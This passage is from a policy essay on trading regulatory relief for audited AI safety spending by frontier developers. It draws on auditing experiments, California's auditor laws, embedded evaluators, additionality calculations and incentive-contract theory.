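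The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report. Yet the factories that disclosed what they paid for an audit spent about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average. Proper measurements would have cost more than that at most of these factories, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

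The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes at once. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund that covered the measurements and a modest profit. An independent agency made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

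Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. In the reformed group, the rate was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly at the factories that had not hired them, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. An honest audit of an AI developer would likewise have little effect unless the government acted on bad results.

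The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the pay for accuracy helped, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The re-check is the hardest part to copy for AI. A second agency can measure emissions from the same chimney again, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a study of hidden goals in AI models counts as safety research. Re-checks of a developer would therefore work best on facts such as chip-hours, payroll and the dates of tests. Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors, and few organisations have the expertise to audit a frontier developer. A government could start by choosing at random from three or four approved firms and rotating them.

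The central fund is much easier to set up. Each developer would pay a fixed fee into it, and the government would choose and pay the auditor. If an audit of the hypothetical developer cost $5 million a year and the re-checks another $1 million, the fee would be 1.2% of the extra $500 million.

### Paying auditors to keep looking

A flat fee makes an auditor less eager to please the developer, but it gives the auditor no reason to work hard. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, explain why paying the auditor for each violation it finds can fail to solve this problem. They model a market in which the government licenses private regulators, and every AI company must use one. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies see how much effort their regulator makes, then choose between developing safely and skipping precautions to move faster.

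Suppose good detection costs a regulator 1 unit and the government pays it a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. If the regulator invests in detection, companies that respond to its effort behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit. If it doesn't invest, the companies take risks, but the regulator loses nothing. Regulators therefore learn to stop investing, and the companies remain unsafe. A larger bounty would not help, because a regulator that deters every violation never collects it.

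Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator, then takes the money back from any that fail to detect unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same numbers, a regulator that invests deters unsafe behaviour, keeps its 1.2 units and comes out 0.2 ahead. One that doesn't invest misses the violations and loses the payment. In general, the incentive works if:

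payment > extra cost of good detection ÷ (1 − p²)

Here p is the chance that a regulator making little effort still catches an unsafe company. The formula squares p because the regulator has to catch both of two competing companies to keep its money. The payment has to exceed 1 unit if p is zero and 1.33 units if p is 50%, because a regulator making little effort will then sometimes catch both companies anyway.

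In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, vigilant incentives led many, but not all, regulators to invest when society would want companies to be safer. Higher payments led more regulators to invest, but also slowed companies whose work carried little risk. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large ones may plan ahead, whereas the simulated companies imitate successful rivals. The bounty fails even when everyone plans ahead.

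Vigilant incentives depend on the government discovering what regulators missed, which the model assumes will happen. If it discovered only one miss in five, a regulator that made no effort would keep its payment 80% of the time, so the payment would have to exceed 5 units to make good detection worthwhile. Waiting for accidents to expose bad audits would be even less reliable, because catastrophic accidents are rare. A safety deal should therefore pay the auditor whether or not it finds relabelling, but hold back part of the fee until a re-check confirms the work.

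### Relief without a reliable check

Since 2001, the US customs service has offered companies lighter inspection in return for better security. Importers that join the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) agree to protect their supply chains against terrorists, and customs officers treat their shipments as less risky. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the programme's checks in *Cargo Security* (2005). Officials began granting the benefits after reviewing information that importers submitted about their own security, before anyone had checked it on site. They had completed on-site checks, called validations, for only about a tenth of certified members.

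GAO also found the validations too weak. Customs officials agreed the scope of each one with the company, and had not worked out how many they needed to do. An importer with poor security could therefore join and face less scrutiny than it would without the scheme. The same could happen if a government gave an AI developer lighter supervision based on a well-written safety framework.

In 2006, Congress divided the benefits into three tiers. An importer now gets limited benefits for acceptable paperwork, more after a validation, and the most if its security exceeds the minimum. Customs must revalidate members at least every four years. GAO reported in 2008 that customs still had trouble verifying members' security practices. In 2017, it found that data problems prevented customs from determining whether members were getting the benefits it had promised. A government needs records of both the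 relief it gives and the safety work it receives.

Banking regulators went further and let banks measure their own risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could calculate how much capital it needed using its own models, if supervisors approved them. A bank that estimated lower risk needed less capital.

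Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (working paper, 2016), using the fact that banks moved their loans to the model-based system at different times. The risk estimates that banks gave regulators understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based system defaulted more often than loans under the simpler standard rules, but required less capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. Large banks gained the most, and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that did not use the models.

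Supervisors had approved these models, which shows that approving a company's method is no substitute for checking its results. AI developers that test their own systems for dangerous capabilities have a similar opportunity to understate risk. Their errors would be harder to detect because catastrophic AI accidents are rare, whereas loans default often enough for researchers to compare predictions with outcomes. The interest rates suggest another check. An auditor can compare what a developer tells the government with what it tells its board, its insurer or others for its own business reasons.

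### California's two tiers of auditor

California was the first state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026.

AB 1405 sets up a compulsory lower tier of auditors. Starting January 1, 2029, the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone not registered with the state from selling or conducting a covered audit, which assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor mainly has to describe its services, qualifications and methods, and the state does not endorse the auditor. SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The state will write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over problems such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

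Registered auditors must not have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They cannot audit systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company in the previous 12 months. During an audit, the people conducting it cannot seek or accept a job with the company. An earlier version of the bill would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, which would have given auditors less reason to impress a future employer. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

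Each audit report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access. A safety deal could copy this requirement.

Under both laws, however, the company can choose its auditor and pay it a normal fee. An IVO cannot accept a fee that depends on the results of its assessment, but a company that dislikes an honest report can hire someone else next year. Neither law includes the random assignment, central payment or routine re-checks that Duflo and colleagues tested. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, so officials could at least re-check an audit after a complaint.

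Unlike Illinois, California doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. The legal protection offered to those who volunteer for an audit shrank as the legislature revised SB 813. A March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

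That is worth much less to a developer. If courts would hold the invented developer liable for half of its expected $600 million a year in accident losses, an audit that lowered that share to 45% would save it $30 million a year. An audit could also hurt the developer in court if managers ignored a danger the audit had identified.

The two laws would not automatically cover an audit of the deal's $800 million, because no California law sets a level of safety spending. A registered auditor could still do the work, but the deal would have to impose the independence and reporting rules.

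On September 18, Newsom brought forward some of the deadlines in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for designating IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Require auditors to register | January 1, 2029 | No change |

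The order also gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16, 2026 to advise on stronger measures. One would require every large frontier developer to host IVOs on its premises for regular audits. Another would have IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The agency had earlier estimated that running the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under a previous version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

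### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have promised to host outside evaluators without waiting for a law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

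Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An arrangement like this could break AB 1405's independence rule if the work were a covered audit.

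Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, that would average at least $200 million a year. The reported pledge has no baseline or definition of safety investment, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is new or what would break the pledge.

METR has more independence and deeper access. In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share most information with them as they would with a colleague. METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval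 to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, while METR's researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His objection applies most strongly to a general search for danger. Six people could much more thoroughly check a narrower question, such as whether safety teams received their share of compute.

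OpenAI's progress has been less clear. It dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive company information, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Whoever is right, an auditor will learn very little from interviews if employees think they could be fired for answering questions. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct by the auditor, and a safety deal should give the developer's staff similar protection when they speak to the auditor.

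The reported terms task the embedded evaluators with assessing risks but do not cover checking how much the company spends. The evaluators could do much of that checking, because they can already talk to safety teams and examine internal records. They would also need access to the accounts and a right to keep working there if the developer disliked their findings. Anthropic's pledge is voluntary, so a government that relied on these evaluators should write their access into the deal.

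In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposes four assurance levels for comparing such arrangements. AVERI is a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems, similar to the better outside testing that developers already allow. Higher levels require deeper access to the company, and level 4 involves continuous checks meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

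An official could require a higher level of verification for more valuable relief. A short yearly audit might be enough for a tax credit of $125 million, since the government can recover the money if a later audit finds relabelling. A liability shield worth $600 million a year would need much stronger checks, because people injured in the meantime would have lost their right to sue. The hypothetical developer has promised to devote a share of its compute to safety every quarter, so its auditor would need access to the logs throughout the year.

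## Setting the price

An audit can show how much of a developer's reported safety spending is real, but the government still has to decide how much relief that spending is worth. The developer will refuse any deal that leaves it worse off, and the public should refuse if it would lose more protection than the new safety work provides. The public can lose protection if the relief weakens an existing safeguard, or if the deal replaces a rule that would have prevented some harm. Sometimes no amount of relief is acceptable to both sides.

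### How much of the spending is new

Paying for work the developer would have done anyway buys no safety, so the price should depend on additionality:

additional investment = reported increase − increase without the deal − relabelled spending

The hypothetical developer reports raising its safety spending by $500 million. Suppose it would have spent $100 million of that anyway, and another $80 million is relabelled product work. The deal has produced $320 million of new safety investment, or 64% of the reported figure.

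An auditor can estimate the relabelled part by sampling projects, but has no record of what the developer would have done without the deal. The simplest way to estimate that is to project the old budget forward. If research and development spending grows by a third in a year and safety keeps its 3% share, safety spending rises from $300 million to $400 million without a deal. If that growth continued, the developer would be spending about $948 million on safety by the fourth year, and a deal that required $800 million would grant regulatory relief for spending that would have happened anyway. A target of 8% of the budget would avoid this problem because it would rise with the budget.

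A projection also leaves out plans to raise the share. If a government counted the $1 billion Anthropic already expects to invest in safety towards a later deal, it would get no additional investment in return for the relief.

### What each new dollar costs

Suppose the relief is worth $200 million a year to the developer, and $320 million of the $500 million it reports in safety spending is new. The relief then comes to about $0.63 per dollar of new spending, compared with $0.40 per dollar reported.

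The deal costs the developer only $320 million, because it would have spent the $100 million anyway and relabelling costs it almost nothing. With $200 million of relief, the developer is still $120 million worse off. But if the $700 million law from the earlier example has a 20% chance of passing and the deal prevents it, the developer also saves an expected $140 million and should sign. The least relief it would accept is therefore $180 million, the $320 million cost minus the $140 million expected saving.

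Suppose the relief is a liability shield that makes the developer less careful, adding $250 million a year of expected harm. Suppose also that the law would have averted $1.5 billion of harm, or $300 million after allowing for its 20% chance of passing. For the public to break even, the $320 million of new spending must avert $550 million of harm, or about $1.72 per dollar. In the earlier accident example, $500 million of safety work averted $1 billion of harm, or $2 per dollar. At that rate, the new spending averts $640 million, and the public is $90 million better off.

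If the harm from the shield grows in proportion to its value, the public breaks even when the relief is worth $272 million. Any price between $180 million and $272 million therefore benefits both sides. If each new dollar averted less than about $1.64 of harm, no price would benefit both sides.

The $550 million covers only the harm from accidents, not the compensation that victims lose under the shield, which roughly equals the developer's gain. A government that cares more about victims than about the developer's owners should add that $200 million, which raises the required figure to $2.34 per new dollar and makes this a bad deal. A $200 million tax credit would cost the Treasury the same amount but would not weaken the deterrent effect of lawsuits. Each new dollar would then have to avert about $1.56 of harm.

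The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | New investment | Relief per new dollar | Harm each new dollar must avert | Can anyone estimate it for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $320 million | $0.63 | $1.72 | |
| The developer would have spent $250 million anyway, not $100 million | $170 million | $1.18 | $3.24 | Roughly, from past budgets and rivals' spending |
| Relabelling makes up two-thirds of the remaining $400 million | $133 million | $1.50 | $4.13 | Yes, by sampling projects |
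| The relief is worth $300 million to the developer, with no extra harm | $320 million | $0.94 | $1.72 | Easily for a tax credit, poorly for a legal shield |
| The shield adds $500 million of harm, not $250 million | $320 million | $0.63 | $2.50 | No |
| The forgone law had a 5% chance, not 20% | $320 million | $0.63 | $1.02 | Only as a guess about both its chances and its effect |

The two-thirds figure is the earlier rough estimate from the Chinese research tax cut. Relabelling on that scale would make the deal not worthwhile even if each new dollar of safety spending averted $2 of harm.

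In the last row, the law was unlikely to pass, so the public would lose little by giving it up. But averting it would also save the developer only $35 million, and the developer would refuse any relief worth less than $285 million.

### The numbers nobody has

The calculation depends on how much harm a dollar of safety work prevents, and nobody has measured this for a frontier developer. The assumption that each dollar prevents the same amount of harm is also doubtful. Tsoy assumes that each addition of safety data reduces accident costs by less than the last, using a formula that Gordon and Loeb applied to computer security breaches in 2002. A curve of that shape can match the accident example exactly, with expected harm of $2 billion a year at $300 million of spending and $1 billion at $800 million. On that curve, the deal's $320 million prevents about $555 million in harm instead of $640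 million, because it comes after the $100 million that the developer would have added anyway. The public's gain falls from $90 million to about $5 million.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss and is often much less (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). In the accident example, 37% of the $2 billion expected loss is $740 million, so an extra $500 million falls within the limit. This limit is a useful check on extravagant proposals, but it requires an estimate of the expected loss, which is a guess for a rare catastrophe.

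Economists who study extinction risk from AI get much larger numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he models. In his central case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, spending can remove up to half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. His simulations vary the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the right amount can be zero. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was, only that it was far above current spending.

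*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that even at the low risks suggested by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk. That figure is for removing the risk completely. It supports spending more on safety in general, but an official can't use it to estimate what $320 million at one company would achieve.

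*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to the question by modelling how one developer divides its compute. The developer initially gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. A regulator can move compute from customers to safety, provided customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed starting risk. Gan describes these results as a scenario built from risk judgments, so they cannot supply the missing number.

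Gan's comparison of compute sources is more useful for writing a deal. Taking compute from capability research also slows the arrival of more dangerous models, which gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. At that share, Gan finds that taking compute from capability research harms customers less, for the same reduction in risk, than taking it from serving them. A deal could therefore require the developer to take the compute from capability research, although the developer would probably want more regulatory relief in return.

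An official can avoid some of this guesswork by offering a tax credit instead of a liability shield. If the forgone law had a 5% chance of passing, each new dollar of safety spending would need to prevent $0.86 of harm.

### Letting the developer choose from a menu

The developer knows what it planned to spend on safety, what its safety researchers cost, how much of their work will improve its products and how seriously it takes the threat of a law. The government can audit past spending, but it has to rely on the developer for most of this information. A developer that could do the safety work cheaply therefore has a reason to say it is expensive.

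Economists call this private information the developer's "type". *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies a standard result about types, the revelation principle, to AI providers. If some scheme can achieve an outcome, so can one in which each developer reports its type and does best by reporting truthfully. In practice, the government can offer several contracts and infer the developer's type from the one it picks.

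Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how to design such a menu for regulated companies and government contractors. Suppose the government wants a programme of safety tests that an efficient developer can run for $300 million and an inefficient one for $400 million, and it thinks the developer is equally likely to be either. For simplicity, the relief has to cover the whole cost. If the government refunds all audited costs, the developer has no reason to economise and wastes $100 million. If it refunds half, the developer wastes $25 million, assuming waste grows with the square of the share refunded.

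| Offer | Relief if the developer is efficient | Relief if it is inefficient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed price of $400 million | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| A choice between a $300 million fixed price and a full refund of costs | $300 million | $500 million | $400 million |
| A choice between a $350 million fixed price and a lump sum plus half of costs | $350 million | $425 million | $387.5 million |

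The last menu is the cheapest. The government sets the lump sum in the cost-sharing contract so that the inefficient developer just breaks even. An efficient developer that chose this contract would spend $100 million less but get only $50 million less in refunds, so it would make a $50 million profit. It therefore takes the fixed price only if that leaves it at least $50 million. The inefficient developer would lose money at the fixed price of $350 million, so it prefers to share its costs.

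A government that knew the developer's costs would pay $350 million on average. One that doesn't know them pays $37.5 million more, even with the best menu, because half of the time it leaves the efficient developer a $50 million profit and half of the time it pays for $25 million of waste. Laffont and Tirole found that this trade-off is general. The most efficient company gets a fixed price and keeps everything it saves, while less efficient companies share their costs with the government and have less reason to control them.

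The menu works only if auditors can measure costs, because a developer that shares its costs with the government can claim more by labelling other spending as safety spending. The government also needs a reasonable estimate of the range of possible costs and how likely each is. Regulators of railways or power plants can learn this from many similar projects, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their safety programmes differ greatly. A government could start with a menu of two contracts and adjust the prices for later signatories.

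### Environmental projects in place of penalties

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has decades of experience deciding how much legal relief to give companies for voluntary work. When it settles a case with a polluter, it can reduce the penalty if the company carries out a supplemental environmental project (SEP), which benefits health or the environment and is not required by law. The *2015 Update to the EPA Supplemental Environmental Projects Policy* (Giles, 2015) sets out the rules.

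The EPA normally reduces the penalty by at most 80% of the project's estimated cost. It can raise this limit to 100% for projects of outstanding quality that either prevent pollution at its source or are run by a small business, public body or non-profit. The company must still pay a minimum penalty, which is the greater of two amounts. The first is the money it saved by breaking the law plus 10% of the part of the penalty based on the seriousness of the offence. The second is 25% of that part alone.

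Suppose a company saved $2 million by polluting and the EPA adds $10 million for the seriousness of the violation. The minimum penalty is $3 million, so a project can remove up to $9 million. At the 80% rate, removing the full $9 million takes an $11.25 million project. The company then pays $14.25 million in total, compared with $12 million if it had just paid the penalty. A company that agrees to this must want something else, such as better relations with its neighbours. It may also have wanted to do the project anyway.

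The EPA tries to rule that out with an additionality test. The company must certify that it was not already planning the project, that no law or other agreement requires it, and that it has not received credit for it in another enforcement case. The policy also bars projects expected to become profitable within five years, or three for small businesses. It generally excludes overheads, extra staff time and most legal fees from the estimated cost.

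An AI deal could copy the certificate and the profit rule, but it could not exclude staff time, because researchers' pay is one of the main costs of safety work. Capping relief at 80% of reported spending would also protect the public less than it appears to. If the hypothetical developer received $400 million of relief for $500 million of reported spending, and only $320 million of that spending was new, each new dollar would cost $1.25 in relief.

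The federal government has repeatedly changed its position on whether these projects are legal. In March 2020, the Justice Department, which represents the EPA in court, told its environmental lawyers to stop including the projects in civil settlements with private defendants. Clark had concluded that they violated the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which requires money owed to the government to go to the Treasury, and he repeated this reasoning in *Guidance Regarding Newly Promulgated Rule Restricting Third-Party Payments* (2021).

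The department withdrew that ban soon after President Biden took office, Bloomberg Law reported, but a regulation restricting such settlements remained. The attorney general lifted the remaining ban on May 5, 2022, according to Flyer, Webster and Savage's *DOJ's Cautious Return To Supplemental Enviro Projects* (2022). The Department of Justice then withdrew the 2022 guidance in a memo, *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Third-Party Settlements* (2025). The memo does not mention SEPs by name, but Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *DOJ Prohibited Supplemental Environmental Projects (SEPs)* (2025) treats it as a ban on them.

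Crowell & Moring's *Is there a Role Anymore for Supplemental Environmental Projects* (2025) gives the same interpretation of the memo. The law firm notes that federal lawyers used the projects much less after 2022 than they had before the first ban. States such as California still accept them, and federal officials can too where a statute expressly allows it, as the Clean Air Act does for diesel emissions.

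### Six months of extra drug sales

American drug companies can earn six more months without generic competition by testing a medicine in children. Congress created this paediatric exclusivity in 1997. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) specifies the studies it wants, and the reward lasts six months however much they cost.

*Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues) estimated the costs and benefits for nine drugs. It used trial reports and industry databases to estimate the cost of the studies, and recent sales to estimate the value of six more months of market exclusivity. After tax, the median cost was about $10 million and the median net gain was $134 million. Net results ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. The highest return was more than 73 times the cost of the studies.

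Five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 22% of all the drugs submitted in those years, so the typical gain was probably lower. But *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar spread in a later sample. Trials for four cancer drugs cost on average $39 million per drug, and the extra exclusivity brought in between $42 million and $741 million in revenue, though the companies' profits were smaller.

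The programme overpaid because the value of six months of exclusivity depends on a drug's sales, which are largely unrelated to the cost of testing it in children. Li and colleagues also calculated the returns for three months, which some critics had proposed. The median net gain fell to $64 million, still several times the typical cost, while the worst loss grew to $11.1 million. A shorter reward would have saved patients and insurers a lot of money, but companies with lower-selling drugs would have had even less reason to take part.

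The programme did better at producing studies that companies would not otherwise have done. In 1994 the FDA had encouraged companies to study their drugs in children without requiring it, and got very few new studies. By the time Li and colleagues wrote, the reward had produced more than 300 studies, and over 115 products had new information on their labels. The FDA can also require paediatric studies for some new drugs, but this has not worked quickly either. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found that 54.7% of drugs with required studies due by the end of 2024 had paediatric information on their labels by then, and that the information took an average of 5.6 years to appear.

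Companies earn the exclusivity regardless of their trial results. One drug in the sample by Li and colleagues, for depression and anxiety, was not shown to work in children, and its label gained a warning about suicidal behaviour. The reward for AI safety research also needs to be independent of the results, since a developer rewarded only for reassuring findings would have a reason not to look for dangers.

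Preemption and liability shields could repeat the programme's pricing mistake. If a shield is worth $600 million to a large developer and $60 million to a small one, and each must spend $320 million on new safety work to get it, the large developer gets a $280 million windfall and the small one turns down the deal.

### Fixed, proportional and auctioned rewards

| Reward | What sets its value | What the government needs to know | Main weakness |
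|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, such as six months of exclusivity | The company's size or sales | Whether the company did the work | Overpays large companies and may not attract small ones |
| Proportional, such as the orphan drug credit | The company's spending | How much it spent, and on what | Pays for spending that would have happened anyway |
| Auctioned | Competition between companies | How to rank their work | Needs several competitors and a reliable measure of safety |

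The orphan drug credit, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel take as a model for AI, reduces a company's tax bill in proportion to what it spends on clinical trials for rare diseases. The rate was 50% until Congress halved it in the 2017 tax law. A proportional credit avoids the largest windfalls that paediatric exclusivity creates, because a company with a bestselling drug gets no more per dollar of research than anyone else.

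The credit is one part of the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs* also lists grants, waived application fees and seven years of market exclusivity. Earlier research found that the exclusivity added an average of only 0.8 years to a new drug's effective patent life. A government should therefore check what protection an AI developer already has before it sets a price for more.

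For the hypothetical developer, the 25% credit on all safety spending costs $0.63 for each new dollar spent on safety, and the version with a fixed $300 million baseline costs $0.39. But a 25% credit will persuade the developer to start only projects that it already expects to return at least 75 cents on the dollar, and these are likely to be the ones that also improve its products. Research that nobody will pay for needs a much higher rate or a direct grant.

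The wording of a credit can also change its value severalfold. ARI illustrates its proposed 25% credit with a hypothetical developer that invests $40 million and gets $10 million, but describes that $10 million as tax-exempt income. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, exempting $10 million of income saves the company $2.1 million, or about 5 cents per dollar invested. A true credit would save it the full $10 million.

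Companies competing in an auction reveal what safety work is worth to them. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose an auction in which every company submits its model to a regulator. The regulator blocks any model below a minimum safety score, pairs the rest at random, and gives the company with the safer model in each pair an extra reward, such as a tax credit. Every company pays for its own safety work, whether or not it wins. Bornstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, companies that take part will exceed the minimum. In their experiments, compliance was 20% higher and participation 15% higher than with a minimum standard alone.

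These results assume that the regulator can reduce safety to a single score and that a higher score always costs more. The first assumption fits frontier models poorly, because safety benchmarks often give conflicting results or measure capability rather than safety.

The contest also might not buy safety for less. If two identical developers compete for a prize that both know is worth $200 million to each of them, standard auction theory predicts that their combined spending to win it will average about $200 million. Each additional dollar of safety spending would then cost about $1 of relief. Because there are so few frontier developers, they could also agree to do only slightly more than the minimum and take turns winning.

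A government could instead hold an auction, asking each developer how much new safety work it would do per dollar of relief and accepting the best offers. This works for a task that only one company needs to do, such as building a test that every developer can use. It works less well for the safety of the models, because the developers that lose the auction will keep training their own models.

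## Making the government's promise hold

A developer usually receives the regulatory relief over several years but has to start spending on safety at once. In the meantime, a new president, a new Congress or a court could take the relief away. A developer that doubts the government's promise will ask for more relief for the same safety work or refuse to sign.

### Why a government might not keep its word

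The most obvious danger is what economists call hold-up, in which one side changes the terms after the other has made an investment it cannot take back. Suppose a developer builds a $400 million data centre to meet the deal's security standard. The centre has no other use and costs $40 million a year to run. The government promises $150 million a year of relief for five years, so the developer expects to come out $150 million ahead. Once the centre is built, the government cuts the relief to $50 million a year. The developer keeps the centre open because $50 million still covers the running costs. But it loses $350 million over the five years, so a developer that foresees the cut will not build the centre.

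Even a well-meaning government can have trouble keeping a promise, because a promise that was the best policy when it was made can stop being the best policy once the other side has acted on it. This problem is called time inconsistency. For example, an agency might promise not to fine developers for dangerous capabilities they report, so that developers search for them thoroughly. Once a developer reports that its model helped testers design a pathogen, the agency already has the information and voters want a penalty. If the agency gives in, other developers will search less thoroughly.

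The ratchet effect arises when good performance now brings stricter demands later, which gives a company a reason to hold back. Suppose the developer could spend $150 million on research that would cut the yearly cost of its extra safety work from $500 million to $400 million. If the relief stays fixed for five years, the developer saves $500 million and the research is worth doing. If officials review its costs every year and cut the relief by whatever it saves, the developer keeps only the first $100 million, less than the research cost, so it doesn't do the research. New York's fines for developers that break their own safety frameworks create a mild ratchet, because a company that writes an ambitious framework risks fines it could avoid by writing a vague one.

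Developers also fear that the government will use what they disclose against them. The deal gives the auditor access to compute logs, test results and staff interviews, any of which could support a fine, a lawsuit or an order to withdraw a model. A developer that saw Anthropic switch off its best models after the export controls of June 2026 could reasonably ask what would happen if it reported a dangerous capability in one of its own models.

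### Legal power to make the promise

A promise can also fail because officials had no power to make it or made it in the wrong way. In November 1997, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA (1997), issued a directive that offered employers fewer inspections if they ran better safety programmes. According to the court opinion in FindLaw's *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor*, OSHA listed about 12,500 relatively dangerous workplaces for comprehensive inspection before the end of 1999. An employer that joined the Cooperative Compliance Program came off the list, and its chance of inspection fell by 70–90%. In return, it had to run a safety programme that dealt with every hazard, including those no OSHA rule covered, and generally follow voluntary industry standards.

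The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, sued, arguing that OSHA should first have published a proposal and considered public comments, as federal agencies must for most rules. OSHA replied that nobody had to join. In April 1999, a federal appeals court sided with the Chamber. The judges called the programme's voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures", because an inspection can burden an employer as much as a fine.

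The court suggested that OSHA would have had a better case if employers had only inspected themselves in place of an equivalent official inspection. The programme became a substantive rule because OSHA asked employers to do more than the law required. An exchange of regulatory relief for safety investment is also meant to get developers to do more than the law requires. A contract negotiated with one developer might avoid being treated as a substantive rule, but a standing offer to every frontier developer would closely resemble OSHA's directive.

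The defect was easy to fix, since the court left OSHA free to reissue the directive after taking comments. An AI agency should take comments before any developer spends money. The lawsuit came from businesses, the group OSHA was offering to inspect less. Similarly, a developer that dislikes a deal could ask a court to cancel the relief its rivals rely on.

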